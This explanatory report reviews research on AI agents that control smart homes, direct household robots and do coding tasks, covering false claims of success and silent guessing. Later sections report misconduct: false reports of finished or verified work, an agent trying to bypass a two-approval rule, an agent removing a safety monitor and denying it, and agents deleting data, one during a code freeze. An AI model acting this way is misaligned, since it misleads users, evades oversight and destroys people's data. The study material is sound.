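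*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also simulates the rooms. Its simulator updates temperature, humidity, light and air quality every tenth of a second, depending on which devices are running. Agents have to query it to learn anything about the home. For a vague complaint such as "It feels too sticky here in the living room", the agent passes if it looks up the room's devices and humidity falls. The lookup requirement is there to rule out lucky guesses.

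| Model | Explicit commands | Vague complaints | Vague complaints the home can't resolve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 44% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 60% | 56% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 80% | 50% |

In the last column, the right response is to explain the problem, for instance that every cooling device is already at its maximum. GPT-5.1 did so only half the time, though it was the strongest model on complaints the home could resolve. GPT-4.1 often identified the problem but acted anyway. When asked to warm a kitchen with no heat pump, it ran the one in the living room.

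Some of GPT-4.1's failures were recorded because the simulator checked the lights too early. GPT-4.1 often told lights to fade to their new level over two or three seconds, but the simulator read the brightness immediately. With a three-second delay before the check, its score on vague complaints rose from 44% to 62%. Reading back a device's state too soon can therefore make a successful command look like a failure.

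### Fixed rules before and after a command

The simulator in *SMH-Bench* (2026) checks each command against fixed rules before it takes effect. The device must support the operation, and each value must have the right type and be within the allowed range or list of options. If a command breaks a rule, the simulator rejects it, leaves the home unchanged and returns the result to the agent.

Rules like these would not have stopped any of Sasha's three mistakes. Deep blue is a valid color, and "on" is a valid setting for the robot. In the first exchange, the plan contained no command for the robot, so there was nothing to reject.

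These rules are also weaker for actions scheduled for later. In SimuHome, an agent that sets a lamp's brightness or a fan's speed gets an error message if the command is invalid. Over 40% of the successful runs on explicit commands included a recovery from such an error. When an agent schedules an action, the simulator confirms only that it has stored the schedule, and the agent gets no error message if the command later fails. Seo and colleagues designed it this way because real devices can change between scheduling and execution.

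They then tested whether GPT-4.1 could find its own scheduling mistakes. In 85 failed runs, the simulator prompted the agent every five minutes to review its schedule, then prompted it to check the home once the action was due. The agent corrected 7 of the 85. In a second experiment, the simulator compared the devices with the intended state and notified the agent of any mismatch, and the agent corrected 52.

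The agent could read the devices in both experiments, but in the first it lacked a reliable comparison with the right end state. A fixed rule can supply that comparison when somebody has specified the end state, but nobody has done so for a request like "make it cozy". Seo and colleagues treat the second result as an upper limit, because a real home has no simulator that knows the user's goal.

They suggest that an agent could instead test its plan first in a simulated copy of the home, with the clock sped up, to see what happens. Other developers use simulation for training. *HomeFlow* (2026) generates practice requests from the current state of a simulated home, with an instruction not to ask for anything that is already true.

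More devices still make the task harder. In *SMH-Bench*, models did clearly worse in a home with 135 devices than in simple homes, whether the prompt summarized the home's state or the models could query it themselves.

### Alexa+ and Gemini at home

Companies now encourage people to make vague requests of their assistants. *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+*, a help page for Amazon's language-model assistant, suggests saying "It's dark in this room" and says Alexa will adjust the lights in the appropriate room. In an announcement for developers, Amazon (2026) describes a customer whose child's soccer jersey needs a deep clean but can only be washed cold. From the washer's 30 options, Alexa+ picks a cold enzyme cycle with an extra rinse and a low spin. Both examples are Amazon's own, and it gives no success rate for either.

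Reviewers' experiences with Alexa+ vary. Consumer Reports calls it a big step forward for controlling a smart home, with occasional glitches. In *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, the technology reviewer David Pogue reports that it got about half of 135 tasks right. His tasks ranged from train times to shopping, so that figure doesn't measure how well Alexa+ controls a home, let alone how well it handles vague requests. Amazon replied that most customers have a better experience and that it had begun fixing several of the bugs.

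Some of the faults he found were errors in the assistant's information about the home. The Alexa app listed his Sonos speaker as a smart light, which could mislead any planner that relies on the device list. Others were false reports of what a device was doing. After two wrong songs, Alexa+ announced "Take Five" by the Dave Brubeck Quartet, and 23 seconds of silence followed. When he asked whether it had crashed, it told him the song should be playing. He eventually traced the problem to his linked Spotify account, which Alexa+ was treating as a free account that can't play songs on request. Fortune (2025) describes a similar failure, in which Alexa+ told a reviewer that Spotify was playing when it wasn't. In both cases, checking the player's status before replying would probably have revealed the problem.

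There is less evidence about Google's Gemini-based home assistant. There are the reports of lights and air conditioners that Gemini claimed to have controlled from a smartwatch. The trade outlet Forkast also argues that neither company's new assistant has become reliable, but this is a commentator's opinion rather than a measured failure rate.

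## Household robots: which steps are possible, and whether the work is finished

A model that directs a household robot has to choose steps that are possible right now, then check whether they worked. A smart lamp can carry out a command at almost any moment, but a robot can't pick up a sponge it hasn't found, and it may drop the sponge on the way back.

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system for choosing steps that a robot can carry out. It let a language model direct a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen at Google. When someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?", a language model on its own may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use if the kitchen has none or the robot can't operate it. SayCan planned to find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the user and stop.

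### Multiplying "useful" by "possible"

The robot had a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" or "go to the table". Before each step, SayCan computed two numbers for every skill.

The first number came from PaLM, a large language model from Google. The software gave PaLM the request and the steps chosen so far, then read off the probability it assigned to each skill's description as the next line, rather than letting it write the plan freely. This probability served as an estimate of how useful the skill would be.

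The second number estimated the robot's chance of succeeding at the skill from its current situation. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train this estimate for picking things up. A program practiced in simulation, received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and learned to predict its reward from the camera image. Other skills used simpler rules. For example, putting something down always counted as possible.

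SayCan then multiplied the two:

score = P(skill is the right next step) × P(skill succeeds now)

Multiplying makes sense if a failed skill contributes nothing to the task. The robot carried out the highest-scoring skill, and the software added that skill's description to the list of steps. This repeated until the highest-scoring option was "done".

Suppose someone reports the spill while no sponge is in view. With invented numbers, the first choice might look like this:

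| Step | Useful | Possible now | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| Find a sponge | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| Go to the trash can | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Done | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

Picking up the sponge sounds like the most sensible step, but the robot doesn't choose it because no sponge is within reach. Once the robot finds one, it can pick it up and will probably choose that step next. The *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* project page shows a real run in which the robot chose "find a sponge" over "pick up the sponge" for this reason.

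Without the second number, the share of valid plans fell from 84% to 67%. The drop was largest, from 64% to 18%, for requests where the right plan depended on the starting situation, such as whether the robot was already holding the sponge.

### Valid plans that failed in the kitchen

Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, and in a real one. Three raters judged whether each plan could achieve the request, and three watched the robot and judged whether it had achieved the request. Plans and executions each counted as successes if at least two of the three raters said yes.

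| Test | Valid plan | Successful execution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| Real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| Drawer tasks, 21 runs | 100% | 33% |

If every successful run had a valid plan, the robot failed to carry out about 12% of its valid plans in the mock kitchen and 26% in the real one. The move to the real kitchen hardly affected planning, so rating only the plans would have missed most of the decline.

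The drawer tasks had the widest gap. The robot often failed to open the drawer far enough or close it completely. For these tasks, the estimate of what was possible was only a rule that every drawer skill could succeed if the robot stood next to the drawer, so it did not predict these failures.

### How SayCan decided to stop

The option "done" always had a possibility score of 0.1, whatever the camera showed. SayCan chose it when PaLM gave it a high probability as the next line and no other step scored higher. PaLM received only the request and the list of chosen steps, which included each step whether or not it had succeeded. If the robot dropped the sponge halfway, PaLM would receive the same text as if the robot had delivered it. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that SayCan may lack the feedback it needs when a skill fails.

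Stopping at the right time was a problem even when nothing fell. Most long requests that failed did so because the robot stopped too early, for instance after bringing one of two objects. In a text-only test with no worked examples in the prompt, about half the plans had the right steps, but only 10% also ended with "done" when they should. With 17 examples, both figures were 88%.

Four years later, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) still lists knowing when a task is done among the hardest challenges in robotics. It reports that Google's newest model for directing robots places a video frame in the correct fifth of a task's progress 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

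### Reaching the goal and reporting it

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether an agent finished a task and whether it correctly said so. The 1,000 tasks took place in simulated homes. At each step the agent received one first-person image and a text history of up to 20 turns. It could move, look up or down, act on a point in the image, or report. It received no message about whether an action had worked, because it could then have reported correctly by repeating that message.

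A report ended the run and had to include a status such as "success", "fail", "open" or "off". A program compared the status with the simulator's hidden state and gave two scores. *W* is 1 if the home ended up in the required state. *B* is 1 if, in addition, the agent ended the run with a correct report. This gives four outcomes:

| Goal reached? | What the agent does | Outcome | W | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
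| Yes | Reports it correctly | Verified success | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | Continues until its steps run out | Post-attainment drift | 1 | 0 |
| No | Reports success | Unsupported commitment | 0 | 0 |
| No | Never claims success | Missed execution | 0 | 0 |

Unsupported commitment covers both false reports of success and wrong answers about an object's state. An agent that correctly reports failure still gets a *B* of 0, though Chen and colleagues don't count its report as false.

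The tasks were of eight types, with 125 of each. The table gives *W* and then *B*, in percent, for the strongest model and an open model that often failed to report.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | InternVL3.5-38B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Point to a visible object | 92 / 92 | 79 / 16 |
| Move close to a visible object | 53 / 52 | 58 / 18 |
| Find an object that is out of view | 71 / 71 | 50 / 37 |
| Report whether an object is on or off, open or closed | 95 / 90 | 86 / 55 |
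| Approach an object and operate it | 62 / 61 | 31 / 7 |
| Find an object and operate it | 26 / 26 | 7 / 0 |
| Move objects in several steps | 43 / 42 | 6 / 5 |
| Clear an obstacle, then operate an object | 18 / 17 | 2 / 1 |

InternVL pointed to the right object in 79% of the easiest tasks but correctly reported having done so in only 16%. The gap looks small in the hardest tasks because the model had few successes to report.

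Chen and colleagues compared 20 models and studied ten in detail. These six show the range, again in percent of all runs:

| Model | Goal reached (W) | Also reported correctly (B) | False reports | Any report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58 | 56 | 25 | 82 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47 | 38 | 18 | 57 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40 | 37 | 37 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29 | 25 | 54 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25 | 21 | 70 | 92 |
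| InternVL3.5-38B | 40 | 17 | 10 | 28 |

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal about equally often, but Doubao's *B* was 19.7 points higher. A model can have a small gap between *W* and *B* and still be unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, had a gap of only 4 points because it reported in nearly every run, including 92% of those in which it had not reached the goal.

The agent correctly admitted failure in about 11% of runs with GPT-5.4 and about 1% with each of the other five models. These figures are what remains after subtracting the correct and false reports from all reports.

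### One closed microwave

In one task, the agent started with a closed microwave in view and only had to report whether it was open or closed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 answered "closed". Gemini explained that the door was flush with the front panel. Doubao answered "open" from the same view, and wrote that the door "is observed to be open".

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it couldn't see a microwave. It then turned left, moved forward and reported that a blue microwave on the counter was clearly closed. The answer was right, but it counted as a false report because the microwave in question was no longer in view. A user who received only the word "closed" could not have distinguished this answer from GPT-5.4's.

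### Seeing, stopping and reporting

The microwave task required no action, so Doubao's error must have come from how it read the image or how it turned that reading into a report. Across the ten models, *B* was 5 to 31 points below *W* on tasks of this type. Some of these errors have nothing to do with vision. RoboBrain2.5-4B, one of the other models, scored 0% because it answered "success" or "fail" instead of "open" or "closed".

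InternVL's main problem was failing to stop. It reached the goal in 399 runs but sent no report in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around the home. If a program had ended each of its runs with the report "success", its *B* would have risen from 17% to 29%. The same change would have lowered Gemini's *B* from 56% to 46%.

When an agent falsely claimed success, it had usually made no measurable progress (65% to 88% of cases, depending on the model). Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have misjudged the scene or used the report as a default way to end the run, but they can't tell which from their data.

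They also tested whether better information about individual actions would help. After each action, the simulator reported whether an object was too far away to use and whether something had blocked the agent's path. Gemini's *W* rose by 13.9 points and its *B* by 13.0. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but its *B* rose by only 0.9, and it more often ran out of steps without reporting. Feedback about failed actions is evidently not enough for every model to judge whether the whole task is finished.

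It is unclear how far these rates apply outside the study. The homes were simulated, the agents kept no earlier images, and the requirement to report may have prompted claims that the agents would not otherwise have made. The wording of the prompt seems to matter less. The prompt warned agents not to claim success from appearances alone, and removing the warnings changed *B* by at most 4.8 points in the 20 open model configurations that the researchers retested.

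### Newer agents

*RUIBench* (2026) has evidence on why agents falsely claim to have finished a task. It tested two coding agents on robot tasks, and 82% of Claude Code's failed runs and 71% of Codex's ended with a claim of completion. A separate judge, given only the final images the agents had received, recognized 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. The agents therefore had usable evidence of the failure when they made most of these claims. They also made most of them without taking another look. These figures alone don't show how often the judge would reject a task that was finished.

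Some newer models report failure much more often than those in the 2026 home study. In *ICLWorld* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs and declared the task done in the other 24%. In one run, it had to load four blocks into a box but couldn't get the first into place, and it reported that it could not correct the block's position. Claude Opus 5.5 more often declared unfinished tasks done.

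A user who is told that a task is done needs to know how often that claim is false. *RoboARCade* (2026) measured this for six combinations of model and setup. An Astra model had the lowest rate, with 20 false claims in the 60 runs it marked complete. OpenAI's Sol had the highest, with 15 in 24.

### Checking a real kitchen

A simulator stores the position of every object, so a program can check whether a task is finished, but somebody still has to decide what counts as finished (the postcondition). *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) describes a task in which a DeepSeek model washed the soap, put it in the bathtub and stopped. It met only one of three conditions, because the task required the soap to be in the tub's basin, which the simulator treats as a separate place. Gemini 3.8 made the same mistake but then moved the soap. A person might have accepted the soap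 in either place.

A robot in a real kitchen can't look up whether the cup is on the table the way a program can check a database for a refund. The robot's readings of its own body are a poor substitute. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReViP*, made a real robot close its gripper too early, so that these readings suggested a grasp while the camera showed that it had missed the cup. The model controlling the robot, which outputs movements rather than text, continued to the goal without the cup in 46 of 50 trials. Reading back the gripper's state would have confirmed only that it had closed. When the body readings were hidden from the model, the robot continued without the cup in 17 of 50 trials, but its success rate in normal runs fell from 70% to 40%.

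Another way to check a robot's work is to show a recording of it to a model that can judge images. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 robot attempts. The best judge had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.50. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether two parts are properly in contact, no judge scored above 0.60.

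The researchers also read the reasoning of one judge, Gemma-4-31B-it, and found that it tended to count doubtful cases as successes. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl and the bowl is empty in every later frame, but the judge wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl.

Training a model on robot recordings can help it judge whether a familiar robot has succeeded. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 95.2% balanced accuracy on new recordings of one model of robot. The training gave no advantage on recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, where the trained judge would rank a random success above a random failure 89.0% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the model it was built from.

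## Coding tasks with missing details: asking, assuming or guessing

A coding agent reads, edits and runs software through its tools. It has an advantage over a household robot, because the files it can open often contain what a request leaves out. Suppose someone asks for "an export button on the sales page" and doesn't mention a file format. The agent has four options:

- Look for the answer. If every other page exports CSV files (a plain spreadsheet format), this one probably should too.
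- Ask the user.
- Pick CSV, keep the choice easy to reverse, and say in the work report that CSV was an assumption.
- Pick CSV and don't mention it.

Assuming and guessing can produce identical code, in which case a state diff would look the same too. If the model reports "I assumed CSV" and not just "export button added", the user can object immediately. Otherwise, they may not find out about the format until a colleague can't open the file.

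### Bug reports with the details removed

To measure what missing details cost, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, started from 500 real issues (bug reports and similar requests) in open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with tests that a correct fix must pass. They had GPT-4o shorten every issue to a summary that kept the technical terms but lost most of the detail, especially code snippets and error messages. Six models then worked under three conditions:

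1. *Full*: the agent gets the original issue.
2. *Hidden*: the agent gets only the summary and can't ask anything.
3. *Interaction*: the agent gets the summary, and its prompt requires it to ask questions. GPT-4o plays the user and answers only from the original issue and a list of the files that need changing.

Every model fixed more issues when it asked questions than when it worked from the summary alone, with a largest relative gain of 74%. But none matched its success rate on the original, full issues. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-issue rate, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Claude Sonnet 4 also took more steps when it asked questions, about 75 per issue compared with 65 without them.

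The experiment may understate how much guessing hurts performance. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled a gap correctly from what it had learned in training, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that this inflated its score in the hidden condition. The issues are public, so a model's training data may include the discussion or even the fix, but it would not include a company's private code.

Other features of the design probably make asking look more useful than it would be in practice. The simulated user was always available and, unlike many real users, knew which files to change. The summaries were also vaguer than most short issues that people write, which tend to include some code or an error message.

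### Noticing that something is missing

In that experiment the agents had to ask, so they didn't need to notice that details were missing. A second experiment gave each agent either the full issue or the summary and let it choose whether to ask. A neutral prompt said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and a stronger one said that asking was critical to success. "Needless" below is the share of full issues where the agent asked anyway, and "missed" is the share of summaries where it didn't ask.

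| Model | Needless, neutral prompt | Missed, neutral prompt | Needless, strong prompt | Missed, strong prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures when the prompt encouraged questions. Llama mostly asked more questions whether or not details were missing, and Qwen never asked any. So a developer can't reliably fix silent guessing by adding "ask if unsure" to the prompt, at least with models of this generation.

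The experiment counted only questions in an agent's first three turns. That may be unfair to an agent that searches the code before it asks, which is often the better habit. When they had to ask, both Claude Sonnet models searched the code first, then asked about things only the user could know, such as the expected behavior. DeepSeek and Qwen asked right away, partly about details they could have found in the code. Qwen needed about six questions per issue to get roughly as much information as Claude Sonnet 4 got from four. DeepSeek's questions were often too technical for the user to answer.

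Asking sometimes seemed to help even when the agent could have found the answer itself. Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 60% of issues when it had asked which files to change and 38% when it hadn't. The agent chose when to ask, so the issues in the two groups may have differed in other ways. Qwen did slightly worse after getting the file locations, because it still searched for the same files.

### Longer tasks and newer models

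Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed one or two details from tasks that can take an agent dozens or hundreds of steps. They then ran agents on each shortened task to find out whether the missing details mattered. They called a task *outcome-critical* if every run failed, *divergent* if some runs succeeded but the results varied, and *benign* if the agents reliably filled the gap.

Tasks were excluded if removing a detail left a different but complete request. For example, "find me all users between the age of 18-34" can become "find me all users". No agent could tell from the shorter request that an age limit was missing, so neither asking nor careful reading would help.

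The final set has 285 tasks: 100 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, 100 tasks that use tools from various connected services (MCP-Atlas), and 85 office tasks in a simulated software company. Each model got three attempts per task and passed if at least one succeeded. These are the results for software repairs:

| Model | Passed without asking | Passed when it could ask | Runs with a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
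| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 72% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 was the only model that asked questions often, and the only one that gained much. Small differences in score don't mean much, because chance alone can apparently move a score by 7 points. Gemini 3 Flash's score for partial progress rose by that amount when it was allowed to ask questions, even though it never asked one.

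The models asked much more on the tasks with connected services than on the software repairs, perhaps partly because they can find more of the missing details in a code repository. Of the software repairs, 35 were benign, compared with 20 of the tasks with connected services. Claude Opus 4.5 passed all the original versions of the tasks with connected services. It passed 47% of the shortened versions, and 78% when it could ask questions.

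The scoring favors agents that guess, because an agent that guesses differently on each attempt needs to be right only once in three attempts. A user normally gets one attempt, so the gap between guessing and asking may be wider in ordinary use than these figures suggest.

It also matters which detail is missing. On LHAW's tasks with connected services, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 92% of those that lacked background context, but only 37% to 42% of those that lacked part of the goal, a constraint or an input. *AM-Bench*, by contrast, found that unclear constraints barely affected completion, probably because it scored compliance with the rules separately, whereas a wrong threshold or filter in LHAW makes the result itself wrong. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much each type of missing information affects success on software tasks and uses the results to train models to ask better questions.

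Vague wording can be worse than leaving a detail out. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas the gap could be easier to notice when the detail was deleted. Their 285 tasks use deletion, but people who make vague requests tend to write phrases like "the file".

### When a question is worth the interruption

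A question interrupts the user, holds up the work until the answer comes, and uses up some of the user's patience. Pu and colleagues argue that an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the answer is greater than these costs. A simple version of the rule is:

ask if P(assumption is wrong) × cost of correcting it > cost of the question

The numbers in these two examples are invented. If CSV has a 20% chance of being the wrong format for the export button, and changing the format takes ten minutes, the expected loss from assuming CSV is two minutes. Asking isn't worth it if the question takes five minutes of the user's time. A request to "clean up the database", however, might include deleting an old customer table that would take three working days (1,440 minutes) to rebuild. Even if there's only a 2% chance that someone needs the table, the expected loss is about 29 minutes, so the agent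 should ask.

The same rule applies to the other options. Unlike a silent guess, checking how other pages export their data makes a wrong assumption less likely, and it requires nothing from the user. Stating the assumption makes a mistake easier to correct than if the model had guessed silently, because the user can catch it before other work depends on it.

The rule depends on the user knowing the answer and on the model having a decent estimate of how likely its assumption is to be wrong. The experiment with full and shortened issues suggests that many models are bad at estimating this.

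Models respond to what they're told about the downsides of asking questions. Pu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the tasks with connected services in batches of 300 runs, changing one note in the prompt between batches. Its average score was 39.3% when it couldn't ask questions.

| What the prompt said about the user | Questions asked | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 56.0% |
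| Nothing | 186 | 62.6% |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 63.1% |
| Waiting to answer; do not guess | 266 | 64.9% |

The agent asked the busy user 124 questions, with a gain of 16.7 points. At 186 questions the gain was 6.6 points larger, and another 80 questions added only 2.3 points, which could be chance. So the agent seems to have saved its more useful questions for the busy user. But nobody measured how much the questions would burden a real person, so the table can't show when the agent should have stopped asking.

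The office tasks also suggest that asking more often has limited value. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 87% of runs and gained 6.5 points, while Gemini 3 Pro asked in 18% and gained 4.8. An LLM judge found that, in the runs where GPT-5.2 asked questions, it asked too much in 38% and too little in 21%. The most common fault across models was poorly phrased questions, often several combined into one.

Timing probably matters too, since an answer helps less once the agent has built other features on its guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks of long tasks don't vary when the clarification arrives.

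### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

AI companies publish rules for how their models should handle these choices. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It treats this as misunderstanding the task rather than making a mistake in carrying it out. To avoid such misunderstandings, the model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. For requests that are only partly possible, which smart-home models handled badly, the document says the model should state what it can't do and then attempt the rest.

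According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects an agent with an underspecified request to fill in missing details on its own rather than ask about every one, while carefully controlling side effects.

A new version of OpenAI's Model Spec replaced the 2025 text in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment where their instructions are silent, but must stay faithful to what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that follows instructions "only literally" fails in cases the user didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" takes the decision away from the user. The model should instead raise consequences the user may have overlooked, without treating its prediction of what the user would choose as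 the user's decision. In Mowshowitz's summary, a model given an ambiguous request should cover the possible readings if it can, and otherwise ask or offer a safer alternative.

Users can now explicitly override the rule about controlling and communicating side effects, which nobody could override before. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though when he consulted an AI model, its answer was that the change made no practical difference. Another rule, which users can't override, requires the model to treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a test. A model therefore shouldn't delete something based on a guess that it is working in a test system.

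Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. That is a weakness for vague requests, because it's much harder to say whether "clean up" covers three old installers and a folder called "misc" than to agree that an agent shouldn't delete the whole desktop.

Anthropic's rules are broadly similar. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for Claude, and the company uses it in training. Claude is meant to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally and to stay within the scope of what people have asked it to do.

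These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week before publishing it, the company said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Guesses in Anthropic's daily work

There is some evidence on how often a strong model guesses in real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are two configurations of the same model, examines 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished version inside the company. Claude itself searched the transcripts for clear, fixable problems and for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. Anthropic then grouped the problems and published one example from each of five groups:

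| Problem | Uses, out of 886 |
| --- | --- |
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 |
| Ignored an explicit instruction, format rule or required step | 4 |
| Invented key details that it had never observed | 3 |

The largest group amounts to about 1 use in 22. The true rate of guessing is probably higher, because the search would find little trace of guesses that turned out to be right or that nobody questioned. But a model did the search and may have flagged some harmless statements.

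In the example from that group, an employee had just launched a change to a live system and asked Claude to monitor it. After about six minutes Claude reported "No error movement at all so far", and an hour later it still found no reason to switch the change off. It had searched the logs for only one type of error and found none, but some 77,000 errors had accumulated under other names. After the incident was discovered, Claude also underestimated the number of affected requests by a factor of about 20.

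The request to monitor the launch apparently didn't specify which errors counted, and Claude picked one type. Counting all errors by name would have exposed the problem. A more exact report, such as "no errors of this type; I haven't checked others", would also have exposed it, because the employee would have known what was unchecked.

Claude later said the launch had caused an alert that went off about three and a half minutes before the launch. It was repeating a subagent's claim and hadn't compared the two times. It found the mistake only after the employee asked whether it was sure.

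In another case, Claude skipped an even simpler check. A user asked it to rebuild a revenue report. Claude was supposed to examine the new workflow's structure and run it, but it only examined the structure before announcing that the work was "Verified end-to-end". The user ran the workflow and immediately got an error.

Sometimes the missing detail was in Claude's own notes. Claude needed screenshots while improving a website, so it built a screenshot tool that could have taken control of the user's browser. It noticed that the user was in a video meeting in that browser and wrote that it shouldn't interfere, but it used the tool anyway. It found out only afterwards, from a note, that the user preferred a different tool, which then did the whole job in one run.

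A model can also read too much permission into a request. One user wanted some code changes merged urgently. The rules required two approvals for one of the changes because an agent had written it. Claude tried to list the user as the author, which would have reduced the requirement to one approval. It was following an instruction it had saved earlier in its own notes. The user had said the merge was important, but that was no reason to think they wanted to skip a review, and asking would have settled it. A permission check blocked the attempt.

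Anthropic reports more generally that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internals suggests that the model recognizes these actions as violations while carrying them out. If so, better detection of missing details would not prevent all such actions, and permission checks like the one that stopped the merge would still be necessary.

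## Agents that destroyed data by acting on an assumed state

A permission check stopped Claude from merging that change without a second approval. In the incidents below, nothing stopped the agents from destroying files or databases that somebody needed. Each agent assumed the system was in a certain state and ran commands that depended on it without checking first. Most of the evidence comes from the people who lost the data and the companies whose products they were using. It shows how such losses can happen, but not how often.

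### Gemini CLI: moving files to a missing folder

In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs typed commands on the user's computer. He asked it to rename the folder he was working in and move the files to a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, describes what followed, based on a post that Gupta has since deleted:

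1. Gemini ran a command to create the new folder. The command failed, but Gemini continued as if it had worked.
2. It ran commands to move the files there.
3. It listed the old folder, found no files, and reported that this stage of the work was complete.

Moving a file to a missing folder can destroy other files because the Windows "move" command can also rename files. If a folder called "project" exists one level up, `move notes.txt ..\project` puts the file in it. If no such folder exists, the same command moves the file up one level and renames it "project". The "copy" command can similarly treat a destination as either a folder or a new filename. Microsoft's Raymond Chen (2009) describes a customer whose setup script copied a cover sheet to a folder before the step that created the folder. Windows used the folder's name as the name of the new file, and swapping the two steps fixed the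 problem.

Suppose an agent moves three files, one at a time, to a folder called "project" that doesn't exist:

| Command | What happens | Files whose contents survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `move notes.txt ..\project` | The notes become a file called "project" | Notes, budget, photo |
| `move budget.xlsx ..\project` | The budget becomes "project" and replaces the notes | Budget, photo |
| `move photo.jpg ..\project` | The photo becomes "project" and replaces the budget | Photo |

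The photo is still there under the wrong name, and the other two files are gone. The old folder is empty, as it would be if all three moves had worked, so listing it (Gemini's third step) can't show that files were lost.

According to an MS-DOS help file, *oem.hlp*, "move" overwrites an existing file without a confirmation prompt. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion of the case, copied on the site frontpage, says newer versions of Windows show a prompt when a person types the command, but not when a script runs it.

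Gupta may not have lost his files this way. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records that the moves reportedly overwrote all but one file. That explanation apparently comes from Gupta, who wrote that he knew almost nothing about how these Windows commands work and had used AI for the analysis. The commenters found two problems with it. Gemini had tried to move all the files with a single command, which fails on Windows if the destination isn't a folder. The last file should also have survived under the folder's name, but it didn't appear in the listing. One commenter suspected that Gemini's restrictions on working outside its own folder had interfered, but couldn't explain where the files had gone.

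If the new folder really was missing, checking that it existed before moving anything into it would have stopped the sequence under either explanation.

When Gupta asked for his files back, Gemini couldn't find them. It wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that the moves had sent the files to "an unknown location". If the moves did overwrite the files, the second statement was wrong, because most of the files no longer existed. Fortunately, Gupta was working in a folder he had set aside for experiments.

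### Replit: a deletion during a code freeze

Replit is a platform where people build software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. After nine days, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he told the agent to freeze the code, that is, to change nothing. SaaStr says he warned it eleven times in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent still deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

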